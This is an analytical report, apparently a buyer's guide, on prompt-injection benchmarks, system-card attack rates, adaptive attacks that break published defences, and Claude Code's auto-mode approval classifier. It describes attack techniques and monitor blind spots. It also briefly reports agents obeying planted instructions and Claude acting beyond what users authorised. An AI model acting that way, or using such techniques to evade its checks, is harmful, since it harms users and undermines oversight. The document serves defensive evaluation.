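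Opus 4.8's own card lists the 0.5% success rate for browser attacks with safeguards that VentureBeat reported in June. The July card lists 0.08% for the same model with Auto Mode, or one successful attempt in 1,290. Both cards list 31.5% without safeguards, so the improvement probably came from the protections and not from weaker attacks. A buyer who sees either low figure needs to know which protections produced it and whether the product has them.

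The browser table has no figure for probes without Auto Mode, a configuration that some Claude Cowork customers use. Anthropic states that the probes, which are a safeguard, are always on in Cowork. The 3.7% figure for Opus 5 is for the model without probes, and the 0% figure is for the model with Auto Mode, so neither applies to a Cowork customer who has turned Auto Mode off.

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, applies the 0% result to the whole problem. The result is good, but with only 129 scenarios tested, it is compatible with a true share of up to 2.8% broken among scenarios of the same kind. Opus 4.8 with Auto Mode had already let through only one attempt, so most of the protection in this test came from the safeguards. A company that builds its own browsing agent on Opus 5 without equivalent protections should use 3.7% as its starting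 estimate.

Safeguards can also lower the share of attempts that succeed without lowering the number of scenarios broken. With probes on, the share of successful desktop attempts against Opus 4.8 fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14. The extra scenario is probably due to chance. The probes stopped some attacks in each weak scenario, but with 200 tries the attacker still found others that worked.

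Extended thinking also affects the attack success rate, but not always in the same direction. It cut the rate against Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser the rate was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without (17.8%). A developer who turns thinking off to save money may therefore make an agent safer or less safe, depending on where the agent is used.

Resistance to prompt injection on one surface doesn't carry over to another, either. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 29.7% of browser attempts. Also without safeguards, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in coding and in the browser, though Opus 5 did better on a desktop and on the Gray Swan benchmark.

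### One benchmark, two editions

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two cards, but the benchmark had also changed. Gray Swan runs new attack competitions and updates the benchmark with what it learns. The edition in the Anthropic card for Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

This also helps to explain why OpenAI reported 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic reported 20.0%. Anthropic's figure comes from the benchmark's first edition, with attacks from the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's comes from a set of 1,810 attacks, including some from April. A buyer should therefore record a benchmark's edition along with its name.

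On the enlarged benchmark, Fable 5.1 had the best result of any model in Anthropic's chart, with an average 1.0% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. The card shows that this rate varies widely by surface: 4.1% on a desktop, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. A buyer of a desktop agent should use the desktop figure, and a buyer of a mail assistant that works through programmed connections should use the tool-use figure.

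Second, Anthropic reports only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so five more would have doubled the rate. The result is strong evidence that these attacks rarely work against Fable 5.1, but it's too imprecise to distinguish Fable 5.1 from a competitor with a rate of 1.5%.

In 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs, Anthropic's misuse safeguards passed the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found no sign that this made the results worse. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered, and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered. But the "Fable 5.1" score measures the two models combined, and a product built on the API with a different fallback configuration uses a different combination.

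### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The Gray Swan benchmark is a static test, meaning every model faces the same attacks. Participants in a public competition wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan kept those that worked against many models. For coding and desktop work, Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks with practice. In the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade on the scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones.

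Among Anthropic's models, Fable 5.1 is the hardest to attack on the benchmark, while Opus 5 is the hardest to attack with Shade.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Shade in coding, share of attempts | Shade in coding, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

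All of these results were measured without probes. With probes on, Shade succeeded in 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 0.39% against Opus 5, so Opus 5 still had the lower rate.

The results differ most for Fable 5.1 in coding. On the benchmark, an attacker had a 0.3% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, while 9.26% of Shade's individual attempts succeeded. The scenarios were different, but so was the attacker's preparation. Shade had practised on the scenarios used in its test, while the benchmark's attacks had not been written for Fable 5.1 or any later model. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who has time to prepare.

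Anthropic considers Shade's conditions generous to the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That argument is reasonable for a company's internal coding agent but weaker for a popular product, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it unnoticed.

A system card may also call attacks "adaptive" when they were not adapted to the newest model tested. According to the later card, professionals developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacks were then applied to newer models. They still work against some of those models without safeguards, but nobody reworked them after seeing how the newest model responded. If the July test used the same attacks, the 0% for Opus 5 with Auto Mode has the same limitation.

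Shade's success rate in coding attempts against Opus 5 also changed, from 0.56% in the July card to 2.68% in the later one, and the number of scenarios it broke rose from 13 to 27. This is probably in part because the later tests include answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, against which 7.03% of attempts had succeeded in July. The result for Sonnet 5 with thinking hardly changed.

A separate error affected the "without thinking" figures. Gray Swan discovered that Claude 5 runs with this label had used thinking, because a default in Anthropic's API had changed. The published rate for Opus 5 without thinking rose from 0.41% to 3.61%, though the fallback may also account for part of the increase. Before relying on a number from a system card, a buyer should look for a correction in the next card.

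### Who chose the test

Gray Swan built its benchmark with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and with several developers whose models it tests. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues on the competition behind the benchmark has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Such a group is less likely to favour one company than a company testing alone, but the developers in it still share an interest in a test on which their models look respectable.

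Anthropic published its rivals' scores on the benchmark. In the July card, the best rival model was Meta's Muse Spark, with a 16.5% chance of a successful attack in 15 attempts. All three GPT-5.6 variants did worse. Terra's rate was 30.4%, between those of Sol and Luna. In the later card, the best rival model was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards against injection, but it tested the other models through their public endpoints (the addresses where developers send requests), which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would put Claude at a disadvantage in the comparison, so this difference doesn't explain Claude's lead.

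The choice of attacks could matter more. Competition participants wrote their attacks for particular models, and those models tend to do worse on a benchmark built from those attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of them, and Anthropic marked its score as not directly comparable. In the later card, Anthropic left out all models that recent competitions had targeted. This makes the chart fairer, but a model's absence from it isn't evidence of how well the model resists attack.

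Anthropic's Shade and browser tables contain only Claude models, so readers can use the cards to compare companies on fixed attacks but not on attackers who refine their attacks through practice.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6

OpenAI reports its internal results as the share of attacks a model resists, rather than the share that succeed. The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives 99.79% for indirect injection, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Subtracting from 100 gives attack success rates of 0.21% and 3.77% per attempt. The card also gives 99.99% for direct attacks, which come from the user. Advertisers would be most tempted to quote that figure, though it is the least relevant to a user worried about an attack in a stranger's e-mail.

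OpenAI's attacker in these tests is GPT-Red, which was trained by self-play, a method in which a model improves by competing in repeated rounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). Astra's training included attacks from GPT-Red, so these tests use the kind of attacker it was trained against. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training. A buyer can ask whether the injection test also used one.

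The Gray Swan result suggests that outside attacks are harder for Astra to resist than those in OpenAI's own test. With safeguards on, attackers had an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts. By the ceiling described earlier, the average attack must then succeed at least about 0.6% of the time, nearly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's test. Both tests show that Astra is much more resistant than Sol, which scored 27.0%.

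Products called "GPT-6" may run on a different model from Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the smaller GPT-6 Sol, which corresponds to an attack success rate of 2.87%, about 14 times Astra's.

In a test reported in the alignment chapter, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where planted messages urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to provoke the behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in use. The prompt-injection chapter also covers hostile text in material the agent reads, but Sol's failure rate there is 3.77%. The difference shows how strongly a rate depends on how hard the test's designers tried to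 make the model fail.

### Gemini 4 and a different ranking

The security company PromptArmor includes Google's Gemini 4 models in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark. The benchmark adds attacks to realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks are based on methods PromptArmor's researchers have found in real products. All models run at medium effort, and the attacker has five attempts. The table shows these results alongside those that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their own models on the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark.

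| Model | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | PromptArmor, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% ± 6.7 |

Opus 5 is ahead of Astra in one column and behind it in the other. PromptArmor's margins of error, which most developers' headline figures lack, show that Opus 5's worse result in the second column could be due to chance. The percentages fit a test of 210 cases per model, which would mean 16 attacks succeeded against Astra and 21 against Opus 5. The larger gap between Carbon and the two Claude models is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol is far weaker than the models above it on both benchmarks.

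PromptArmor had reason to make its attacks strong, because it advertises the highest success rates against leading models. It also says that no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that's right, a seller could quote 0% for Carbon from any other test. PromptArmor's 2.4% would be more useful to a buyer, because a test in which every attack fails can't measure how well a model resists attacks.

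### Text that the user pastes in

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, which is good news for agents that fetch their own material. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), also describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), citing the launch page, reports that the model ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model tested on the Gray Swan benchmark.

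But Opus 5.5 is also more likely than earlier models to obey malicious instructions in text that the user pastes into a request. If an employee pastes an e-mail into the chat window and asks for a summary, the e-mail arrives as part of the user's own message, and the model has to work out from the wording alone which part is the request. When an agent fetches the same e-mail with a tool, the harness labels it as tool output, which gives the model at least one signal that the text came from elsewhere.

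Anthropic mentions the problem in the card's executive summary and discusses it in the alignment chapter. Digital Matters looked for a percentage showing the size of the effect and found none. Opus 5.5 is less safe than Opus 5 for one of the most common things office workers do with a chatbot, but a buyer who read only the injection tests would conclude that it was at least as safe for every use. CaMeL has a similar gap because it trusts whatever the user submits.

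An acceptance test for a mail assistant should therefore include the same hostile message twice, once in the mailbox and once pasted into the request.

### From a rate to an office

Suppose a company gives 1,000 employees a mail assistant built on Opus 5, and an attacker sends all of them the same hostile e-mail. On the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, 0.4% of single attempts against this model succeeded. At that rate, the expected number of successful attacks is four.

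That average could be badly wrong for any particular e-mail. The thousand assistants share a model, a harness and a set of tools, and most of their users ask for much the same thing, so the e-mail is more like a thousand attempts at one scenario than one attempt at each of a thousand scenarios. If the assistants resist the attack in that scenario, the e-mail fails on all of them. In the one desktop scenario where attacks succeeded against Opus 5, about 15 of 200 attempts worked. At that rate, the e-mail would work on about 75 of the 1,000 assistants.

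The company should ask the seller for the success rate in the worst scenario and a description of that scenario, then check whether its own employees do anything similar. It should also ask for results from the model it will receive. If the seller has moved the assistant to Fable 5.2, the figures for Opus 5 and the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 no longer apply. The company should look in the prompt injection section of Anthropic's November card, which Mowshowitz lists as section 5.2.

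## Test against attackers who adapt

A system card covers the scenarios its developer chose, not a buyer's own mailbox, tools and permissions, so a company that gives an agent access to anything valuable needs its own security test. The result depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the system's responses. Some defences that stop 99% of attacks in a static test fail more than 95% of the time against an adaptive attacker.

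### AgentDojo as a static test

Many of the CaMeL tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich. It combines 97 ordinary requests with attackers' goals to make 949 scenarios. The requests are set in an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack.

In a typical static test, the hostile text in every scenario comes from the same template, with a blank for the attacker's goal. Anyone can download the template, including developers of defences. A filter that blocked every message containing the template's first sentence would get a perfect score, but an attacker could beat it by rewording that sentence. Even without cheating, developers who keep fixing the failures they find with the same attacks will push those attacks' success rate towards zero, whether or not the agent becomes harder to attack in other ways.

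*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared AgentDojo's fixed template with several adaptive attackers. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, the template succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in 84.1%. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the template succeeded in 4.1% and the best adaptive attackers in 6.2%, or four and six of 97 scenarios. A buyer who saw only the template results would miss most of the difference between the two models. Haiku 5.5 did well, but the attackers ran on fairly small open models, and a better-equipped attacker might succeed in more scenarios.

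An attacker needs little information to adapt. Ma and colleagues gave their automated attacker only the success or failure of each attempt, and it was still more effective than the fixed attacks against many defences that had looked strong.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the same effect in January 2025 on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was then among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the success rate rose to 81% when its staff and Britain's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace requests and tested them on others they had set aside.

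The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, which they weren't designed for. An attacker who has studied a model may therefore succeed against a product built on it without knowing much about the product.

CAISI then tested repeated attempts at five attacker goals, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless e-mail to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25. As on the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate rose by less than the formula for independent attempts predicts, because some attacks failed almost every time.

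The average also doesn't show how much the attacks differ in harm. Attackers often succeeded in getting the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could give them control of the computer. They succeeded much less often at stealing the files, but a single theft would be far worse than any number of harmless e-mails. A buyer should therefore ask for each goal's success rate.

These percentages are for a model from 2024, so they don't measure the products now on sale. They still show why testing should include new attacks. The model had improved greatly against the attacks in the benchmark, but a few people undid most of that improvement with a new set of attacks.

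### Twelve defences and stronger attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Ten of the defences were designed to stop prompt injections and two to stop jailbreaks. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of them.

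Their automated attackers all worked in a loop. A program proposed several attacks, tried them on the defended system, scored how close each came to its goal, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrote the promising attacks. In the reinforcement-learning version, the scores also trained the model that wrote the attacks. A third version used the target model's internal calculations, but the researchers found this unreliable. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

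| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions around the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters that look for hostile text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
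| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% and up to 95% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. One successful attack presented the hostile action as a necessary step towards fulfilling that request, so repeating the request didn't help.

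The twelve rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The figure for Data Sentinel, for example, is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task in place of the user's.

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on their attackers' computing power, and they let attackers see the confidence scores of the filters they attacked. Most real attackers have neither advantage, so a developer could object that the tests gave attackers too much. The results for MELON give some idea of how much knowledge of a defence matters. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. An attacker who knew this design succeeded 95% of the time, and one who didn't still succeeded 76% of the time.

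An "adaptive" attacker can mean two things. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who knows how the defence works from one who keeps refining an attack by trying it on the target. A seller who says its tests were adaptive may mean either, so a buyer should ask about both.

On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case, even though they had only limited feedback. The comparison favours the humans because it sets hundreds of people against one program. Still, a skilled person may succeed where an automated tool fails, so a clean result from the tool doesn't rule out a successful attack.

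Not every defence fails nine times in ten. Most of the twelve were added to models with little resistance of their own, whereas the best current models have been trained extensively to resist injection. Damianakis and Psounis tested Haiku 5.5 with no added defence, and none of their adaptive attackers broke more than 6.2% of scenarios. Designs such as CaMeL are a separate case because they don't depend on recognising hostile text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

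### The Gray Swan competitions

A public competition lets many people attack the same models under the same rules. Gray Swan held one from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. When the organisers reran a selection of the successful attacks, most models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. For these models, which are now obsolete, indirect injections were the greater danger, with an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

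The next competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, covered only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tool use, 15 coding and 8 operating a computer. Four scenarios belonged to a trial round, so the published rates for each model cover the other 37.

To win, a participant usually had to get the agent to carry out the harmful action, such as marking an urgent message as read, and to give the user no hint in its final reply that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. In seven scenarios only the action counted, and in two only the reply counted.

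This second condition makes the attacks more realistic, because a user who notices a strange action may still be able to limit the damage. It also lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also met the condition for the reply. The 16% figure is more useful to a buyer worried about a bank statement leaving the company, because the statement has leaked whether or not the agent mentions it.

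Participants could also read the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about 67,600 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate from all attempts, which is fairer because participants mostly submitted attacks that already looked promising.

### Half a percent of attempts, a third of scenarios

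Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate of the 13 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

In the same set of attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 per attempt, but less than three times as vulnerable by the number of scenarios broken. Opus 4.5 withstood 199 out of 200 attempts, yet attackers still found a way to misuse it in more than a third of the scenarios.

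The two figures are consistent because each scenario faced many attempts, about 320 on average for Opus 4.5. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios. They broke 13, so the successes were concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak, though participants also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. The low average is little reassurance to a buyer whose agent does the kind of work found in one of those 13 scenarios.

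For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. They would probably have found more successful attacks in a longer competition.

Success rates also varied by setting. Across all models, 4.8% of attempts succeeded in tool use, 3.1% in operating a computer and 2.5% in coding. Opus 4.5 was an exception, as its highest rate, 1.1%, was in operating a computer. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from records of real coding sessions, which may resemble the material used in safety training. If so, the lower rate in coding reflects how they built the test as well as how safe coding agents are.

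### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the organisers took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Success depended strongly on which model an attack had broken in the competition. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%. The attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

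Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack must exploit a more basic weakness to get past a well-trained model, and that weaker models share it. The evidence fits this, but 44 attacks are a small sample, and participants could reuse what they learned from one model on another. Some attacks were clearly very general. One group of 63 almost identical texts, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

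A low attack success rate gives a buyer little evidence of security if the seller tested a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones. If a seller switches a product to a cheaper, less resistant model, attacks developed for the better model will probably work on the new one.

A more capable model isn't necessarily more secure. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against more capable models, but the correlation was weak (−0.31), and with so few models it could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the larger models did resist attacks better. The developer's training methods seem to matter more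 than general ability, so a capability ranking can't replace a security test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions and comparative tests as a way for users to learn how much risk each model carries.

### Why these are not rates of real attacks

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would first have to find out which tools an agent has and what its user is likely to ask. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models, so a finished product may be better protected than the models tested in the competition.

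"Upper bound" is too strong if it means that no attacker could do better. The rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts. An expert working alone could succeed much more often. The requirement to deceive the user excluded many harmful actions, and nobody tested attacks that build up over several turns of a conversation.

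A company also can't use the rates to estimate how many attacks to expect, because the competition didn't measure how often agents encounter hostile material in use. Its results are most useful for comparing models and identifying the kinds of scenario in which agents are vulnerable.

Individual results also depend partly on chance. Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same models those attacks had originally broken. One success shows that an attack can work, but repeated runs are needed to measure how often it does.

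### Thousands of copies of one attack

Sellers sometimes support a security claim with the number of attacks they used in testing or training. That number means little if most of the attacks are variations on the same idea. To investigate this, He and colleagues used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to build separate collections of successful attacks against the small open model Qwen3-4B. They trained one copy of the model to resist each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods not used in training either one. Two of the methods were adaptive, with up to about 250 attempts per task.

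| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, out of 560 | 33.4% | 68.8% |
| Successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Highest success rate against the trained model | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. He and colleagues attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, repeating it is the easiest way to earn reward. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording, so a rephrased old attack can pass. When the researchers sorted the attacks by how they misled the model, they found that few new methods appeared in either collection after an early point.

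The evidence for this comparison is thin. The final test had only 40 tasks, so the two rates amount to 19 and 11 successes, a gap that could be due to chance. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The researchers repeated the experiment with another model and another training method, making four comparisons in all. PISmith's collection did worse in three of them, but apart from the first, the differences were only one or two tasks.

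A third tool, which He and colleagues designed to look for new kinds of attack, better supports their explanation. It collected 8,299 attacks, more than either of the other tools, and training on them brought the highest success rate down to 20.0%. It also had the best result in the other three comparisons. Training on many attacks therefore does no harm if they are varied.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in which a general adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker that used only one technique, faking the structure of a conversation, broke 64%. The general attacker could use that technique too but didn't exploit it fully. A buyer should ask a seller which kinds of attack its testers tried and how many attempts each kind received, as well as the total.

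### A security test for the mail assistant

A buyer can run the same kind of test on a smaller scale. The tester can be a security firm or a skilled employee, but should not be someone who configured the assistant. The buyer first gets the seller's written permission and sets up test accounts like those in the acceptance test. The mailbox contains invented documents, including a fake bank statement, and every outside address belongs to the tester.

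The map of permissions shows what to test. For the mail assistant, the buyer might choose four harmful outcomes: the assistant sends out the bank statement by e-mail, sends out its contents in a calendar invitation, omits an urgent message from the summary, or books a false meeting. Hostile text can arrive by three routes: in an e-mail, in a calendar invitation or in something the user pastes into the request. Pairing each outcome with each route gives twelve scenarios. Before testing, the buyer writes down exactly what counts as a successful attack in each one. An action counts even if the assistant reports it to the user.

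The tester should receive the tool descriptions, the settings, the user's request and an explanation of the safeguards, and should see the assistant's replies and tool calls after each attempt. This is more than many real attackers would know, but testing with less information mainly measures how well the seller keeps these details secret.

**Attempt budget.** Making 100 attempts for each scenario takes 1,200 runs. These would cost about $1,400 at $1.20 a run, which is what Kryukov and Petrov paid for their coding tests. The tester's time will probably cost more. An automated tool can make many of the attempts, but a person should make some as well. The tester records the type of each attack and tries several types in every scenario, so that the attempts aren't all rewordings of one idea.

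If 100 attempts at a scenario all fail, the true success rate for attacks like these is probably below 3%. If 300 attempts all fail, that limit drops to 1%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack the tester didn't think of.

The tester works on each scenario until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out, even if the assistant seems safe. The tester then reruns each successful attack 50 times from the same starting state. If an attack works in 10 of those runs, its success rate is about 20%, but could plausibly be from 10% to 34%. The final report gives the number of scenarios broken, the number of attempts each one took and the success rate on the reruns.

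The buyer should decide before the test which results would rule out the product. A reasonable rule is that if any attack gets private data out of the company, the assistant loses the permission that allowed the attack. Blocking the wording of that attack isn't enough, because an attacker can rephrase it. If the seller offers another fix, the tester should get a new budget and a description of the fix, and try to get around it.

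The tester also records whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that stops whenever it sees suspicious text may be secure but isn't useful. In one of the tests by He and colleagues, the filter PromptGuard cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-4B from 46% to 0.2%. But with the filter on, the agent completed 16% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 32% without it. The ordinary acceptance test should therefore run with the same safeguards switched on as the security test.

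A test result applies only to the version tested, so the buyer should save every successful attack and run it again several times after each update. These reruns cost little and quickly show whether an old weakness has returned. A successful attack is a reason to act, but a clean result doesn't show that the new version is safe, because the saved attacks don't adapt to it. The buyer should therefore search for new attacks, with a full budget, whenever the product gets a new model, a new tool, wider permissions or a change to its safeguards. Sellers can change the model without any visible difference in the product, so the contract should require them to announce such changes in advance.

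## Worked example with automatic approval in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic changed how its coding agent, Claude Code, gets approval for risky actions. In new sessions on most paid plans, a second AI model now decides whether to allow them, instead of the user. Anthropic calls this setting auto mode and said its tests showed it was at least as safe as approval by a typical user. Twelve days after the change took effect, a security researcher published an attack that got past auto mode. Anthropic, outside firms and academic researchers have all published figures on auto mode, so a buyer can trace the safety claim from its original wording to its current one.

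### Approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. By August, the figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that, because most requests are for harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too. Other figures in Anthropic's August 7 announcement are stronger evidence. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, so for many users the realistic alternative to auto mode was no review.

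Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed.

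The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk, so 13.6% may understate how often a developer guarding a live database would refuse a request. But the testers' refusal rate fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely cause because the stakes were equally low throughout, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

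Anthropic introduced automatic approval partly for safety and partly because it wants customers to leave its models running for hours on large tasks, which isn't practical if the agent stops every few minutes to ask a question.

### A probe and a classifier

Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. When a tool returns a file, a web page or other output, a probe scans the text before the agent sees it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning and passes the text on.

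On the output side, tools that can only read or search run without a check, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the action again with more careful reasoning.

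The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and withholds the results because they may contain text from an attacker. But if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't check whose job it was, because that information was in a tool result.

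When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In March, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history.

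In discussing these results, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. Its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, said auto mode reduced risk but "doesn't eliminate it entirely", and recommended using it in isolated environments.

By the summer, Anthropic employees were making bolder claims. Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After the August announcement, her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company should have called it "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection.

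### The Trajectory Labs test

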